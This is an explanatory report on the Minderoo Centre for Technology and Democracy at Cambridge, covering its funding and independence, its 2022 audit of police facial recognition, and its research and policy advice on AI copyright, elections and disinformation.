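# The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at the University of Cambridge

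## How the centre was founded, funded and led

The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy is a research centre at the University of Cambridge. Its staff study how digital technology, and artificial intelligence in particular, shifts power between companies, governments and the public, and they advise Parliament, government departments and regulators on how to respond. The centre formally opened in September 2021 with money from the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy. Its executive director is the sociologist Gina Neff. The centre is small, with ten core staff and thirty affiliated researchers in March 2024.

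The centre's work is based on two ideas, AI accountability and democratic oversight. AI accountability means the arrangements by which those who build or use an AI system must explain its effects, answer for them and put harm right. Democratic oversight means scrutiny and control of technology by legislatures, regulators, courts and the public it affects. Suppose a firm sifts job applications with software that marks older people down. AI accountability exists if the firm must tell a rejected applicant how the software reached its score and make good the damage. Democratic oversight supports that duty through an equality law, a regulator with power to inspect the software and a court that will hear the applicant's claim. A firm can also explain itself voluntarily, but it can then stop whenever explaining becomes expensive. Neff combined the two ideas in her foreword to the Minderoo Centre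 for Technology and Democracy's *Annual report 2021-2022*, where she gave the aim as "democratic accountability over the increasing power of tech".

### Origins at a humanities institute

The centre developed within CRASSH, the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities, which has brought together academics from different Cambridge faculties since 2001. Two earlier CRASSH projects led up to it. John Naughton, Richard Evans and David Runciman directed "Conspiracy and Democracy" from 2013 to 2018 with Leverhulme funding, and Naughton and Runciman also ran "Technology and Democracy" from 2014 to 2016, according to the centre's profile *Professor John Naughton*. Naughton trained as a systems engineer, wrote a history of the internet and is the technology columnist of *The Observer*. In a fundraising brochure, CRASSH (2021) presented the new centre as building on the conspiracy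 project, whose researchers had found that conspiracy theories were mainstream beliefs in much of Europe and the United States. The technology project is the more obvious predecessor, if only because of its name.

Naughton founded the centre with Steven Connor, the professor of English who then directed CRASSH. Accounts differ on the year. Naughton dates the founding to 2020, and the universities that shared in Minderoo's funding announced it in August of that year. The national register Mapping the Arts and Humanities gives 2021. Neff described April 2021 to March 2022 as the centre's "first full year in operation", and the formal launch fell in the middle of that period. In the centre's announcement, *Professor Gina Neff appointed to lead the Minderoo Centre*, Connor said she would "help expand the capabilities of the Centre", which suggests that it already had some when she was appointed.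 The founders had their funding in 2020 and the centre opened publicly a year later, which would explain both dates.

### A mining fortune and five universities

Andrew and Nicola Forrest set up the Minderoo Foundation, originally called the Australian Children's Trust, in 2001. Their wealth comes from iron ore. Andrew Forrest founded the mining company Fortescue in 2003, and its dividends fund the foundation, as The New Daily reported in *Forrests donate $5b in shares to philanthropic group* (2023). In 2023 the couple gave the foundation another 220 million Fortescue shares, a fifth of their holding. The gift was worth nearly A$5 billion and raised the endowment to about A$7.6 billion, according to the foundation's *Andrew and Nicola Forrest donate one-fifth of Fortescue shareholding to philanthropy*. The Forrests have since stepped back from chairing the foundation. Allan Myers became the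 incoming chair in October 2024, according to its *Media Releases*.

Cambridge was one of five universities in Minderoo's Tech Impact Network. The foundation put A$20 million (US$14 million) into the first round of grants, according to Social TV's *Minderoo Foundation launches $14 million global 'Tech Impact Network'*. Fiona David, the foundation's research chair, said in the same piece that Minderoo had reviewed existing work on AI ethics and found "a massive problem of industry capture", meaning that researchers had come to depend on the companies they studied. The network was meant to fund scholars who were independent of those companies.

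The University of Western Australia received A$4.8 million for a Tech & Policy Lab under the lawyer Julia Powles, who also coordinated the wider project. Her lab worked on the theme the network called "lawlessness", meaning that laws and institutions able to govern technology companies did not exist anywhere. The other two themes were empowering workers and reimagining technology for the public good. The Center for Critical Internet Inquiry at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) received US$2.9 million for research on technology, power and society, MyNewsLA reported. New York University hosted an Initiative on Technology and Society. The University of Oxford's *Minderoo-Oxford Challenge Fund in AI Governance launched* describes the programme of experimental grants that Oxford funded with its gift.

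The size of Cambridge's first gift does not appear to be public. The centre's first annual report has headings for Minderoo's contribution and for other income, but no amounts. UCLA's award comes to roughly A$4.1 million at the exchange rate implied by Minderoo's announcement. That leaves about A$11 million of the first round for Cambridge, New York and Oxford together, which is a loose upper limit on Cambridge's share. How the three divided it is unknown, and Minderoo may have added more later.

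The scheme seems to have faded as a network within a few years. The Minderoo Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence* lists it under 2020 in a timeline of the foundation's AI funding, and Minderoo has since moved on to other partners. The break is clearest in Perth, where the lab received gifts in 2020 and 2021, then dropped Minderoo from its name. It declares "no ongoing affiliation" with the foundation in the University of Western Australia's *UWA Tech & Policy Lab*. Powles left in 2025 to run an institute at UCLA, as UCLA School of Law announced in *Julia Powles joins the Institute for Technology, Law and Policy* (2025). Meredith Whittaker, who had been Minderoo Research Professor at New York University, went to the encrypted messaging service Signal, according to the Wheeler Centre's *Meredith Whittaker*. Minderoo later gave money to Signal's foundation. Cambridge appears to be the only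 one of the original five that Minderoo still funds.

### The advisory board and the claim to independence

The centre calls itself "an independent team of academic researchers". It also carries its funder's name and has given Minderoo a seat on its advisory board. Sarah Wynn-Williams, chief executive of Minderoo's technology programme, Frontier Tech, held that seat in 2022. Naughton chaired the nine-member board, which also included Connor, Runciman, the economist Diane Coyle, the journalism scholar Emily Bell, and Powles, who ran a lab funded by Minderoo. The centre's *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024) lists seven board members as of March 2024. Powles had left, and Emma McDonald, acting executive director of the foundation's Impact Missions, held the Minderoo seat. Impact Missions is Minderoo's unit for responding to threats it considers urgent or existential, including AI.

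Minderoo's seat on the advisory board seems to give it little influence over the centre. Neither annual report describes the board as having any power over appointments, topics or publications, and even if it did, Minderoo would have only one vote in seven or nine. The more serious worry is that Minderoo campaigns on the same questions the centre researches. The Minderoo Foundation's *Frontier Technology* (2022) gives the programme's mission as "to dismantle the power imbalance between big tech and society". The programme's staff used shareholder resolutions against technology companies and helped small Australian publishers bargain with Google. In 2024 Neff described the centre's purpose in similar terms, saying that it existed "to shift the balance of power around digital technologies".

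Naughton and Runciman were working on technology and democracy six years before Minderoo's money arrived, so the foundation did not necessarily dictate the centre's position. A philanthropist with firm views will naturally look for scholars who already share them. But a team chosen for its suspicion of large technology companies is less likely to look for evidence that these companies' power is harmless, even if the foundation never intervenes. The gift agreement would show what rights Minderoo kept, but it does not seem to be public either.

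The centre has a stronger claim to independence from the technology industry. Its core money came from mining, and no technology company appears among the funders named in the 2024 report. By 2024 it also had support from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funding agency, and from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which paid for a programme on technology in humanitarian work. It was a partner in AI4TRUST, a European project against disinformation. Having several funders also gave the centre less reason to fear losing any one of them, though without published accounts outsiders cannot tell how far Minderoo's share had fallen.

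### From four themes to a partnership with business

The University of Cambridge's first outline of the centre, *The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (MCTD) at CRASSH*, describes a five-year programme with five emphases. One was to counter "public ignorance" about technology, partly by training journalists with the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian* and *The Economist*. Another was to find digital tools that had revived democratic life in Europe and help them spread. By the first annual report, the list had shrunk to four themes, public understanding, work, the environment and trust, and the search for democratic tools was no longer listed separately.

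For the centre's environmental theme, Naughton led a team that made a short animated film about the emissions from manufacturing smartphones, and the centre published twelve short polemics by academics on the hidden environmental harm of digital convenience. For its theme of work, the researchers planned a study of "access-washing" and guidelines for infrastructure fair to disabled workers and users.

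None of the four themes included AI by name, but two years later, in the 2024 report, Neff put it first among three priorities. These were responsible AI, with a real say for the people whom automated systems affect; a healthy digital public sphere, in a year of many elections; and digital infrastructure that does not undermine climate goals. The older themes remained mostly as questions about AI. Work was no longer a separate priority, although the centre was then helping the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, with a draft bill on AI and employment. Neff linked the growth of the centre's work to the worldwide debate about AI in 2023.

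A larger change came on 20 July 2026, when the centre joined the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership, a part of the university that works with companies on sustainability. Minderoo backed the move with a new gift, and this time the sum was public: £3 million over three years (Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership, 2026). The gift may overlap with a three-year project on AI "guardrails" that Minderoo says it launched with British partners in 2025, but the foundation does not name those partners. Minderoo presents the gift as part of its diplomacy. The Minderoo Foundation's *8 things to know about artificial intelligence* lists support for the new partnership alongside talks in Shanghai on the risks of the most advanced AI and a campaign at the United Nations.

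The centre's new host, the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership, has a different audience. Its page *AI & Technology* describes work with investors and business leaders to help organisations "assess risk, manage trade-offs and guide responsible adoption". Lindsay Hooper, the institute's chief executive, looked forward to seeing what Neff's team could do with its "global business networks". Neff called the move "another avenue for us to translate research into impact". A month before the move, the centre's entry in the national register still listed "asserting the primacy of democratic values over corporate interests" among its goals.

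These aims are partly compatible. A company that buys AI tools can write explanation and redress into its contracts before Parliament requires them, and researchers who know how such purchases work will give better advice on the law. But AI accountability is also supposed to bind firms that use AI, so a centre that needs their goodwill has a reason to be lenient with them, a version of the capture that Fiona David complained of in 2020. There is little to judge by so far. The institute promised new initiatives "in the near future", but the latest items on the home page of the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy are a writing prize for the researcher Alexa Hagerty, a podcast, a blog post on generative AI and an affiliate's project on labour migration. The page also carries a warning that the "uncontrolled accumulation of power by technology companies" threatens democracy.

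### Gina Neff and Responsible AI UK

Neff studies what digital data does to workers, workplaces and daily life. She was also Professor of Technology and Society at Oxford when she came to Cambridge, according to a 2021 speaker's biography from the Women's Forum. By then she had also worked alongside the industry she criticises. She had led the team behind the *A to Z of AI*, a prize-winning introduction for the general public that became part of Google's free job-training platform and reached more than a million people, and had chaired the board of a social media company called Bright.

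Her publications since then, listed in Queen Mary University of London's *Professor Gina Neff*, include a co-written introduction to human-centred data science, the centre's audit of police facial recognition, an article comparing the technology industry to stage magicians and a study of Replika, a chatbot that people use for companionship. She is Professor of Responsible AI at Queen Mary's Digital Environment Research Institute. She also runs the Cambridge centre, helps to direct the publicly funded Digital Good Network and sits on the boards of the Institute for the Future of Work, Reset Tech and the Social Science Research Council.

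Her largest commitment by budget is Responsible AI UK, a national consortium that funds research on trustworthy AI with public money provided through UKRI. In 2024 the centre put the total at £31 million; Queen Mary puts it at £33 million, and neither explains the difference. By March 2024 the consortium had awarded £1.8 million to "acceleration" projects and £300,000 to international partnerships, and was about to announce larger "keystone" projects. It was also a founding partner of the AI Fringe, a programme of public events around the British government's 2023 AI summit.

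Neff chaired the consortium's strategy group at that time. The group advised the programme's managers and was meant to ensure that the programme drew on earlier publicly funded research and included the wider research community. She has since joined the management as deputy chief executive, according to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Gina Neff*. The £31 million or £33 million was never the centre's budget, and research that the consortium pays for elsewhere is not the centre's research, although Neff's two roles make it easy to credit the centre with the consortium's work. Minderoo's new gift, which averages £1 million a year, is a better guide to the scale of the Cambridge team's work.

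## The 2022 audit of police facial recognition

In October 2022 the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy published an audit of how two British police forces had used facial recognition. Evani Radiya-Dixit, a computer science graduate who had spent a year at the centre as a visiting fellow on a Rotary Foundation scholarship, wrote it. She drew up standards for police use of the technology and applied them to three trials. All three failed to meet the standards, and the centre joined campaigners in calling for a ban on police facial recognition in public spaces.

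### How police match a face

Facial recognition software converts a picture of a face into a biometric template, a numerical description of the face, and compares it with templates from a watchlist, the set of known face images. If the similarity score reaches a threshold that the police have chosen, the software reports a possible match. A lower threshold flags more of the people on the watchlist, but also more strangers who look like them.

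Live facial recognition compares the face of everyone who passes a camera with a watchlist in real time. In their early trials, South Wales Police compiled a watchlist for each live operation, mostly from custody photographs. It could include suspects, people wanted on warrants and people who might need protection. When the software found a possible match, an operator compared the two images and decided whether to intervene, according to Local Government Lawyer. When it found none, it deleted the passer-by's image. Most objections to live use start from the fact that almost everyone who walks past is of no interest to the police.

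Police use retrospective facial recognition after an event. Under Gwent Police's *Policy on law enforcement processing under Part 3 Data Protection Act 2018*, officers compare a still image of an unknown person, perhaps from CCTV or social media, with a database of custody photographs. With mobile-phone facial recognition, an officer photographs someone who cannot or will not give a name and checks the picture in an app. This helps officers identify people without taking them to a police station, according to the UK government's *Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2025).

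### The scorecard

The centre calls Radiya-Dixit's work a sociotechnical audit, meaning an outside assessment that covers a system's accuracy, how people use it, and the law and oversight that apply to its use. A laboratory test can show how often software mistakes one face for another, but not whether the police had good reason to put somebody on a watchlist or what an innocent person can do after a wrongful stop.

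Radiya-Dixit drew her standards from statutes, court rulings, academic work and official guidance, including recommendations from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. She said at the launch, which the centre transcribed in *Assessing police use of facial recognition technology* (2022), that more than 30 stakeholders from universities, government, civil society and police organisations had given her feedback. She thought that existing impact assessments were often too general, and that many dealt only with the law or were meant for the police. She wanted regulators and campaign groups to be able to check police use of the technology.

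Her scorecard has four parts:

- **Legal compliance** covers the Human Rights Act, the Data Protection Act and the Equality Act.
- **Technical reliability** covers accuracy, including differences between ethnic and other groups, and whether police follow sound practice in running the software.
- **Human decision-making** covers how officers review matches, what training they have and who answers for it when someone comes to harm.
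- **Expertise and oversight** covers scrutiny by an independent ethics committee, civil society and the communities that the police scan.

Some of these standards are legal requirements, and others are the researchers' benchmark for good practice. A force can therefore fail the audit without breaking the law, though the centre's phrase "minimum ethical and legal standards" makes this easy to miss.

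### South Wales and the Bridges case

The South Wales live trials of 2017 to 2019, in which the force used the technology in public about 50 times, show how the scorecard works. A court had already assessed much of the force's legal compliance in a case brought by Ed Bridges, a former Cardiff councillor, with the help of the civil rights group Liberty. Bridges argued that the force had violated his right to a private life, data protection law and the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider the need to eliminate discrimination.

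The High Court dismissed the claim in 2019. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found for Bridges on three of his five grounds, according to Biometric Update's *Live biometric facial recognition use by South Wales Police ruled unlawful*. The judges held that the rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. They also found fault with the force's data protection assessment, and held that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. But they rejected the argument that the scanning was disproportionate, and left police free to scan crowds under better rules.

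Radiya-Dixit added that the force had used live facial recognition at a peaceful protest, which interferes with freedom of assembly. In an independent 2018 evaluation of the system, half of the live matches were false even with a newer algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *South Wales Police facial recognition system accuracy improving*. The system also froze or lagged when processing several faces at once, and the cameras performed poorly in low light.

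A system with that many false matches depends heavily on the officer who checks them. The centre concluded that none of the three trials had ensured a reliable "human in the loop" or given people a clear route to redress. The force had an ethics body, but the available notes of its meetings showed no independent expert in human rights or data protection. The force also had not consulted the public or civil society before the trials began.

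### The Metropolitan Police and the phone app

The Metropolitan Police ran ten live trials in London between 2016 and 2019. At one, a Caribbean festival in 2017, officers stopped many innocent people after false matches, Radiya-Dixit said. Her main criticism was that information was missing. The force published some demographic data but did not record the ethnicity or sex of the people whom officers stopped, searched or arrested because of the technology, according to ITPro's *UK police fails ethical tests with "unlawful" facial recognition deployments*. It had also evaluated the software for bias but did not publish the results. No court had ruled on the London trials, but Radiya-Dixit thought one would probably have found them unlawful too, as Greenberg reported in *UK Police Use of Facial Recognition Found to be 'Unethical'*.

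Marking a police force down for not publishing an evaluation makes sense if the aim is AI accountability, because the public cannot act on results it cannot see. But the secrecy is not evidence that the software discriminated, since the unpublished evaluation might be reassuring or damning. Radiya-Dixit and Neff (2023) treated exposing what police do not disclose as one of the uses of an audit in *A Sociotechnical Audit*, their paper for FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

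The South Wales phone trial, which ran from December 2021 to March 2022, was the most recent of the three cases, and Radiya-Dixit noted improvements. She objected mainly to the watchlist. The force had included custody photographs with no clear minimum for how serious the offence had to be, and some showed people who had been arrested but never convicted, whose pictures it had no right to keep.

Both forces defended themselves. The Metropolitan Police told ITPro that they would have welcomed a conversation with the researchers and could have shared newer data. They had moved from trials to regular use in January 2020 and had legal and equality documents on their website. Police organisations had commented on Radiya-Dixit's standards, so the Met's complaint about not being consulted applies to her assessment of the London case, not to the scorecard. South Wales Police said that the court challenge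 had helped them make their use of the technology "responsible, proportionate and fair", and that they were testing further changes.

### From three failures to a ban

In *Join calls to ban police use of facial recognition* (2022), the centre supported a ban, arguing that the law did not protect people well enough and that the trials had failed to meet minimum standards. Neff told Tech Monitor that the risks were far greater than "any small benefit" and urged police to stop using live facial recognition.

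The two reasons justify a pause but not a lasting ban. Police or Parliament could fix most of the faults that Radiya-Dixit found. A force can publish its bias tests, remove unlawful images from its watchlist and appoint a human rights lawyer to its ethics committee. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, responded to the audit by calling for a moratorium until Parliament had passed a new law. A moratorium fits the evidence better than a lasting ban. The centre's wording can perhaps be read the same way, since it tied the ban to a gap in the law, but it set no condition for lifting the ban.

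A permanent ban needs a further argument, such as that police will never meet the standards in practice. At the launch, an audience member asked for a use of facial recognition that would pass the audit. Radiya-Dixit thought one was possible but doubted that current practice came close. Fraser Sampson, then the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, the official who oversees police use of such technology, answered that some use had to be able to pass, or the scorecard was a list of ideals that everyone knew to be unattainable. Nour Haider, a lawyer at the campaign group Privacy International, thought a pass so unlikely that police should be limited to one-to-one checks after the event, in settings such as a police station.

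The other possible argument for a ban is that scanning crowds is wrong even when police do it well. Haider compared it to being constantly stopped and searched. This is the better argument because it would still apply to a force with accurate software and perfect paperwork, but the audit adds little support for it. If someone considers a brief scan and automatic deletion a minor intrusion, three badly run trials give them no reason to change their mind.

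Neff's comparison of risks and benefits also needed evidence about the benefits, but none of the scorecard's four parts is devoted to them. The Metropolitan Police pointed to arrests for grievous bodily harm, drug dealing and assaults on emergency workers. A list of arrests does not show how many of those people the police would have caught anyway, so Neff had a point that nobody had shown the deployments to be effective. But this leaves the size of the benefit unknown and does not show that it was small.

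*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) reports a workshop in which 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and 4 academics discussed and rated 13 uses of AI in policing. All three groups that returned a sheet on live facial recognition rated it a medium risk, to be used only in specific settings and with rigorous checks. None chose "do not deploy", the rating every group gave software that predicts reoffending. They did not choose a ban even though participants were recruited mostly through a police programme on racial disparities and had a particular interest in racial bias. The workshop's small size and recruitment method make it weak evidence of wider public opinion.

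### Old trials and better software

Sampson welcomed the audit. He liked its attention to ethics and oversight as well as algorithms, and thought police could use its questions to test their own confidence that things were "all right". He also complained that critics still cited statistics to police that were four or five years old, which he called "the Pleistocene era" in technology.

The complaint applies to much of the audit. Both live trials had ended more than three years before it appeared. The Court of Appeal had already ruled against South Wales, so its failure on legal compliance was unsurprising, and a different operation had replaced the London trials. Only the phone trial was recent. But Sampson also said that removing bias from an algorithm would not cure biased use of it. The age of the trials matters less on that point, because better software does not fix problems such as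 an ethics committee with no human rights expert.

In April 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, published tests of NEC's NeoFace, the software that both forces used. The centre summarised the results in *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023). At a threshold of 0.6 or above, the Metropolitan Police's live system produced very few false matches, and the differences by race, age and sex were not statistically significant. Differences between groups appeared at lower thresholds. The ten London trials had used 0.55, and the centre said the system would have performed worse for Black people than for white people at that setting.

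The tests weakened part of Neff's argument six months earlier that the technology's accuracy did not justify its invasiveness. The centre accepted that accuracy had improved substantially, but objected that the testing came only after many deployments. It also argued that accurate software could still add to over-policing if officers used it mainly on people of colour, and that accuracy did not resolve concerns about privacy, protest or independent oversight.

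That reply is sound, and the threshold result supports it. The same software can treat groups about equally or unequally depending on the threshold the police choose, so a laboratory certificate is only useful if someone checks the setting when the software is used. But the reply does not show that accurate systems worsen over-policing. To find out, researchers would need the records of stops and arrests that Radiya-Dixit found missing.

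### Regulation and police use since 2025

The closest thing to a second test of South Wales Police was the ICO's audit of that force and its neighbour Gwent, published in August 2025 as the first in a series. The regulator had "a high level of assurance" in their procedures, according to Biometric Update's *ICO 'encouraged' by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law*. Keaney (2025), the regulator's deputy commissioner, wrote in *ICO steps up scrutiny of police use of FRT* that trained staff reviewed the matches and officers had to formally justify each live deployment as necessary and proportionate.

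These procedures address some of the faults that the Court of Appeal and the centre had criticised, which suggests that a force can correct them without giving up the technology. But the ICO's test was narrower than the centre's. It dealt with data protection, did not examine the software in detail and took place with the forces' consent. Keaney called it a "snapshot in time" that did not approve the technology's use by other forces, and announced audits of the Metropolitan, Essex and Leicestershire police. Muncaster (2026) reported in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* that the ICO was still pressing police to follow its recommendations a year later.

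Police use has grown far beyond the early trials. Between October 2025 and March 2026 the Metropolitan Police tested cameras on lampposts and other street fixtures in Croydon, south London. More than 470,000 people passed them and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is roughly one arrest for every 2,700 people. In a crowd that size, a system that wrongly flagged one face in 10,000 would have produced about 47 false alerts. The force plans to put cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. The campaign group Big Brother Watch wants the force to wait for legislation, and cites the case of a man whom police wrongly arrested after a match.

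The Home Office credits the technology with reducing crime as well as leading to arrests. *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that overall crime in Croydon fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year, and that offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. Nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the cameras without comparing Croydon with similar areas that had none. The government has spent £11 million to triple the number of camera vans.

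In the same announcement, on 4 November 2026, the government promised the law that critics had been asking for. Police would have to base live deployments on intelligence that wanted people might be nearby, and any system would need independent testing for bias. A new watchdog could seek an injunction against a force that broke the rules. Sampson had asked for something similar at the launch in 2022, when he said that ethical oversight needed a "so-what capability", the power to intervene or call a halt. The government will add a code of practice for police and another for private companies such as shops.

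These plans would address several of the centre's criticisms but go against its conclusion, because they are meant to let police use facial recognition more widely and with a firmer legal basis. They are still vague. William Webster, the current commissioner, supported them in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, who would decide whether a particular use was acceptable and whether the watchdog would have enough money. He had seen forces run live operations in different ways. As of mid-November 2026, the government had not yet introduced its Police Reform Bill in Parliament.

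The centre's influence is hard to find in any of this. Keaney, the Home Office announcement and Webster's statement do not mention the audit, and no regulator or police force appears to have adopted the scorecard. Bridges, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Big Brother Watch pressed for many of the same safeguards, so the resemblance between the audit and the government's plans is weak evidence of its influence. Researchers have taken more notice of the audit. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, cites it as an example of scrutiny by people who have no contract with the body they examine, and Jorgensen and colleagues cite Radiya-Dixit and Neff for the point that fairness in facial recognition depends on how police deploy it.

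## Surveys, fieldwork and workshops, and the policy advice drawn from them

Outside its work on policing, the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy has mostly gathered evidence by asking people how AI affects their work, and has used the answers to advise ministers and Parliament. Such evidence is useful for learning what people fear and want, but much weaker for judging whether a particular law would help them.

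### Novelists and copyright

Between February and May 2025, Clementine Collett, a research fellow at the centre, surveyed people in British fiction publishing about generative AI. Her 332 respondents were 258 published novelists, 32 literary agents and 42 other publishing professionals. She also ran interviews, focus groups and a forum in Cambridge. The centre published the results that November with the Institute for the Future of Work.

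According to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 51% of the novelists thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, 39% said it had already reduced their income, and 85% expected it to reduce their future income. Two-thirds of all respondents considered romance writers "extremely threatened". A third of the novelists used AI themselves, mainly to look up information, but 97% were "extremely negative" about AI writing whole novels. But 80% of respondents agreed that AI benefited parts of society.

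Novelists who worry about AI had more reason to respond, so these percentages may overstate how worried the profession is. Even a random sample of 258 would have a margin of error of about six points, so the true figure behind the 51% could be below half.

The income figure is harder to interpret, because novelists know when a client stops sending translation work but cannot see how many readers bought an AI-generated romance instead of their own books. The Institute for the Future of Work's *AI, Copyright, and the Future of the Novel* (2026) describes a discussion, chaired by Neff, at which a participant mentioned research on comics makers. In that research, 12% said they had lost work to AI and 24% suspected they had.

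The policy advice in Collett's *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (2025) was mostly about copyright. In December 2024 the government had proposed a copyright exception that would let AI companies copy works for training unless the owner opted out. Of all respondents, 83% thought this would be bad for publishing, and 86% preferred an opt-in system, in which companies would need permission and would have to pay. Collett also called for AI companies to give detailed information about their training data.

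The novelists' preference for an opt-in system is unsurprising, since they would be paid under it, and the survey did not cover AI developers or readers. It is more useful to know that 93% of the novelists said they would probably or definitely opt out. The government's proposal therefore looks like a poor compromise for fiction, because AI companies would gain little British fiction from the exception if the opt-out worked, and novelists would lose control of books they had tried to withhold if it did not.

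Lost freelance income is a weaker argument for copyright reform. Collett said that most authors could not live on novels alone and that AI was taking away the copywriting and translation work they relied on. But a client can replace a copywriter just as easily with a chatbot trained on licensed books. Licence fees might compensate some authors, but those who lost the most freelance work would not necessarily receive the most money.

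The centre had already advised the government on copyright in February 2025, in a joint brief with two other Cambridge research centres. In *AI, Copyright, and Productivity in the Creative Industries*, Glenster, Hampton and colleagues (2025) urged caution about any copyright exception, with or without an opt-out, until the government had done a robust economic analysis. They noted that the creative industries contributed £124.6 billion to the economy and AI companies only £3.7 billion. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the official definition of the creative industries includes software and IT services, while the AI figure leaves out firms that use AI but don't make it.

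Glenster and colleagues admitted that data on AI adoption and productivity in the British creative industries was lacking. That is a reason to wait, and the government has since more or less accepted it. In March 2026 it dropped the opt-out exception as its preferred option and said it would not reform copyright until it was confident that the changes would work. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows a comparison with four of the brief's recommendations:

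| Recommendation in February 2025 | Government position in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Caution about an exception for AI training | No longer the preferred option, but still possible |
| Mandatory disclosure of where training data came from | Voluntary best practice first, perhaps legislation later |
| Encouragement of fair licensing agreements | No intervention in the licensing market for now |
| Copyright in AI outputs only for human authors | A proposal to end protection for works that a computer generates alone |

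The centre probably had little to do with the government's retreat on the exception. The consultation drew 11,520 responses, many of them based on template letters from campaigns. Only 3% of respondents backed the opt-out, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*. The Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *AI, copyright and the UK's creative industries* (2025), which announced the joint brief, came out on the day the consultation closed, and Collett's survey appeared nine months later. Publishers did notice the survey. Lloyd, in *Response to Dr Clementine Collett's report*, assured Pan Macmillan's authors that the company understood their fears.

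Little has happened since March 2026. A House of Lords committee has urged the government to rule out an opt-out exception, according to the law firm Wiggin. More than 10,000 people signed Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, which called for a legal duty to disclose training data. Ministers replied in August that they would look at best practice as part of a wider review. By October the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee could not tell which minister was in charge. In the committee's *AI and copyright* (2026), its chair, Caroline Dinenage, also asked when the government would start the consultation it had planned for the summer on AI copies of people's faces and voices.

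Neff's discussion in January 2026 moved from principles to practical questions, such as what a licence for AI training should look like. The 20 participants, who included writers, publishers, parliamentarians and lawyers, agreed on transparency, payment and control for authors. But they noted that companies trying to build AI responsibly were missing from the government's technical working groups. An agreement among authors and publishers does not settle what AI companies would pay or which records they could realistically supply.

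### Elections and disinformation

The centre's work on elections drew on AI4TRUST, a 17-member European project against disinformation. The members built a platform that automatically monitors social media and news and passes suspicious material to human fact-checkers. Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento, coordinated the project from January 2023 to February 2026. The European Union paid €5.95 million, according to the centre's *Minderoo Centre join international AI4Trust team to tackle online misinformation* (2023).

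In the fieldwork, researchers studied whether fact-checkers and journalists could trust the software and understand its results. They interviewed experts, designed parts of the platform with its intended users and interviewed people again after trials. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, 206 users tried the software over three rounds of evaluation, and the team revised 86 requirements for it. This is a sensible way to find out whether a tool suits its users, but it cannot show whether fewer voters end up believing false stories. That would require comparing people who saw the fact-checks with people who did not.

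Neff and her colleague Stefanie Felsberger co-wrote an early AI4TRUST report on how disinformation spreads, and cited it in written evidence to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, a group of MPs and peers. In *Defending Democracy*, Glenster, Felsberger and Neff (2024) called deepfakes (realistic AI-generated fakes of real people) a "particularly potent threat". They thought fake audio was especially hard to deal with, partly because it often spread on WhatsApp and Telegram, which researchers had studied less.

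They also warned against overlooking "cheap fakes", such as a cropped photograph, a real picture in a false context or a video at the wrong speed. Cheap fakes take less skill than deepfakes and, they wrote, had circulated more widely and done more harm. They cited two reports from September 2019, which were already old. At that time, 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic, and ChatGPT's release was three years away. Generative AI has since removed most of the difference in skill and cost, so the 2019 comparison is of little use for judging elections now.

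The committee shared the worry about deepfakes and raised it in a letter to the prime minister before the July 2024 election, as Byline Times (2024) reported. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, later said there had been no major information operations or cyber incidents during the election, according to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Defending democracy* (2025). An MP on the committee added that, from what members had heard, deepfakes had not caused major problems. Jarvis thought a closer race might have gone differently. The election is weak evidence against the centre's warning, because it was a single case and its result was predictable.

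The centre recommended voluntary codes of conduct for political parties' own use of AI. Glenster and colleagues pointed to elections in Indonesia, Pakistan and India, where campaigners had used AI avatars to improve politicians' images and had made videos of dead politicians endorsing candidates. Later in 2024 the centre again called on Britain's major parties to sign a code on generative AI in campaigning, which suggests that its first call had not persuaded all of them.

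A voluntary code suits the examples from Asia, because parties or their supporters made that material openly and might agree to label it. It would not affect foreign agents or anonymous accounts, because they would not sign it. It would also be weakest in a close race, when a party has most to gain from breaking it and risks only bad publicity. A legal duty to label AI-made campaign material would better fit the centre's idea of accountability.

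### Could disinformation be sabotage?

The most unusual part of the 2024 evidence was a legal argument. The National Security Act 2023 created an offence of sabotage, and Glenster and colleagues suggested that prosecutors could use it against disinformation that a foreign power had organised. Under section 12, in the part of the Act called *Espionage, sabotage and persons acting for foreign powers*, a prosecutor must prove four things:

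1. The person's conduct damaged an asset.
2. The person intended the damage or was reckless about it.
3. The person acted for a purpose that they knew, or should have known, was prejudicial to the safety or interests of the United Kingdom.
4. The conduct had the required link to a foreign power.

An asset can be intangible, and the definition includes "electronic systems and information". The centre argued that this covers information intended to influence an election, and that the third condition is therefore met.

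The argument leaves out the damage, because the asset in it is the disinformation, and somebody who posts a fake recording of a candidate does not damage the recording. Calling something an asset also doesn't prove anything about a person's purpose, which is a separate condition.

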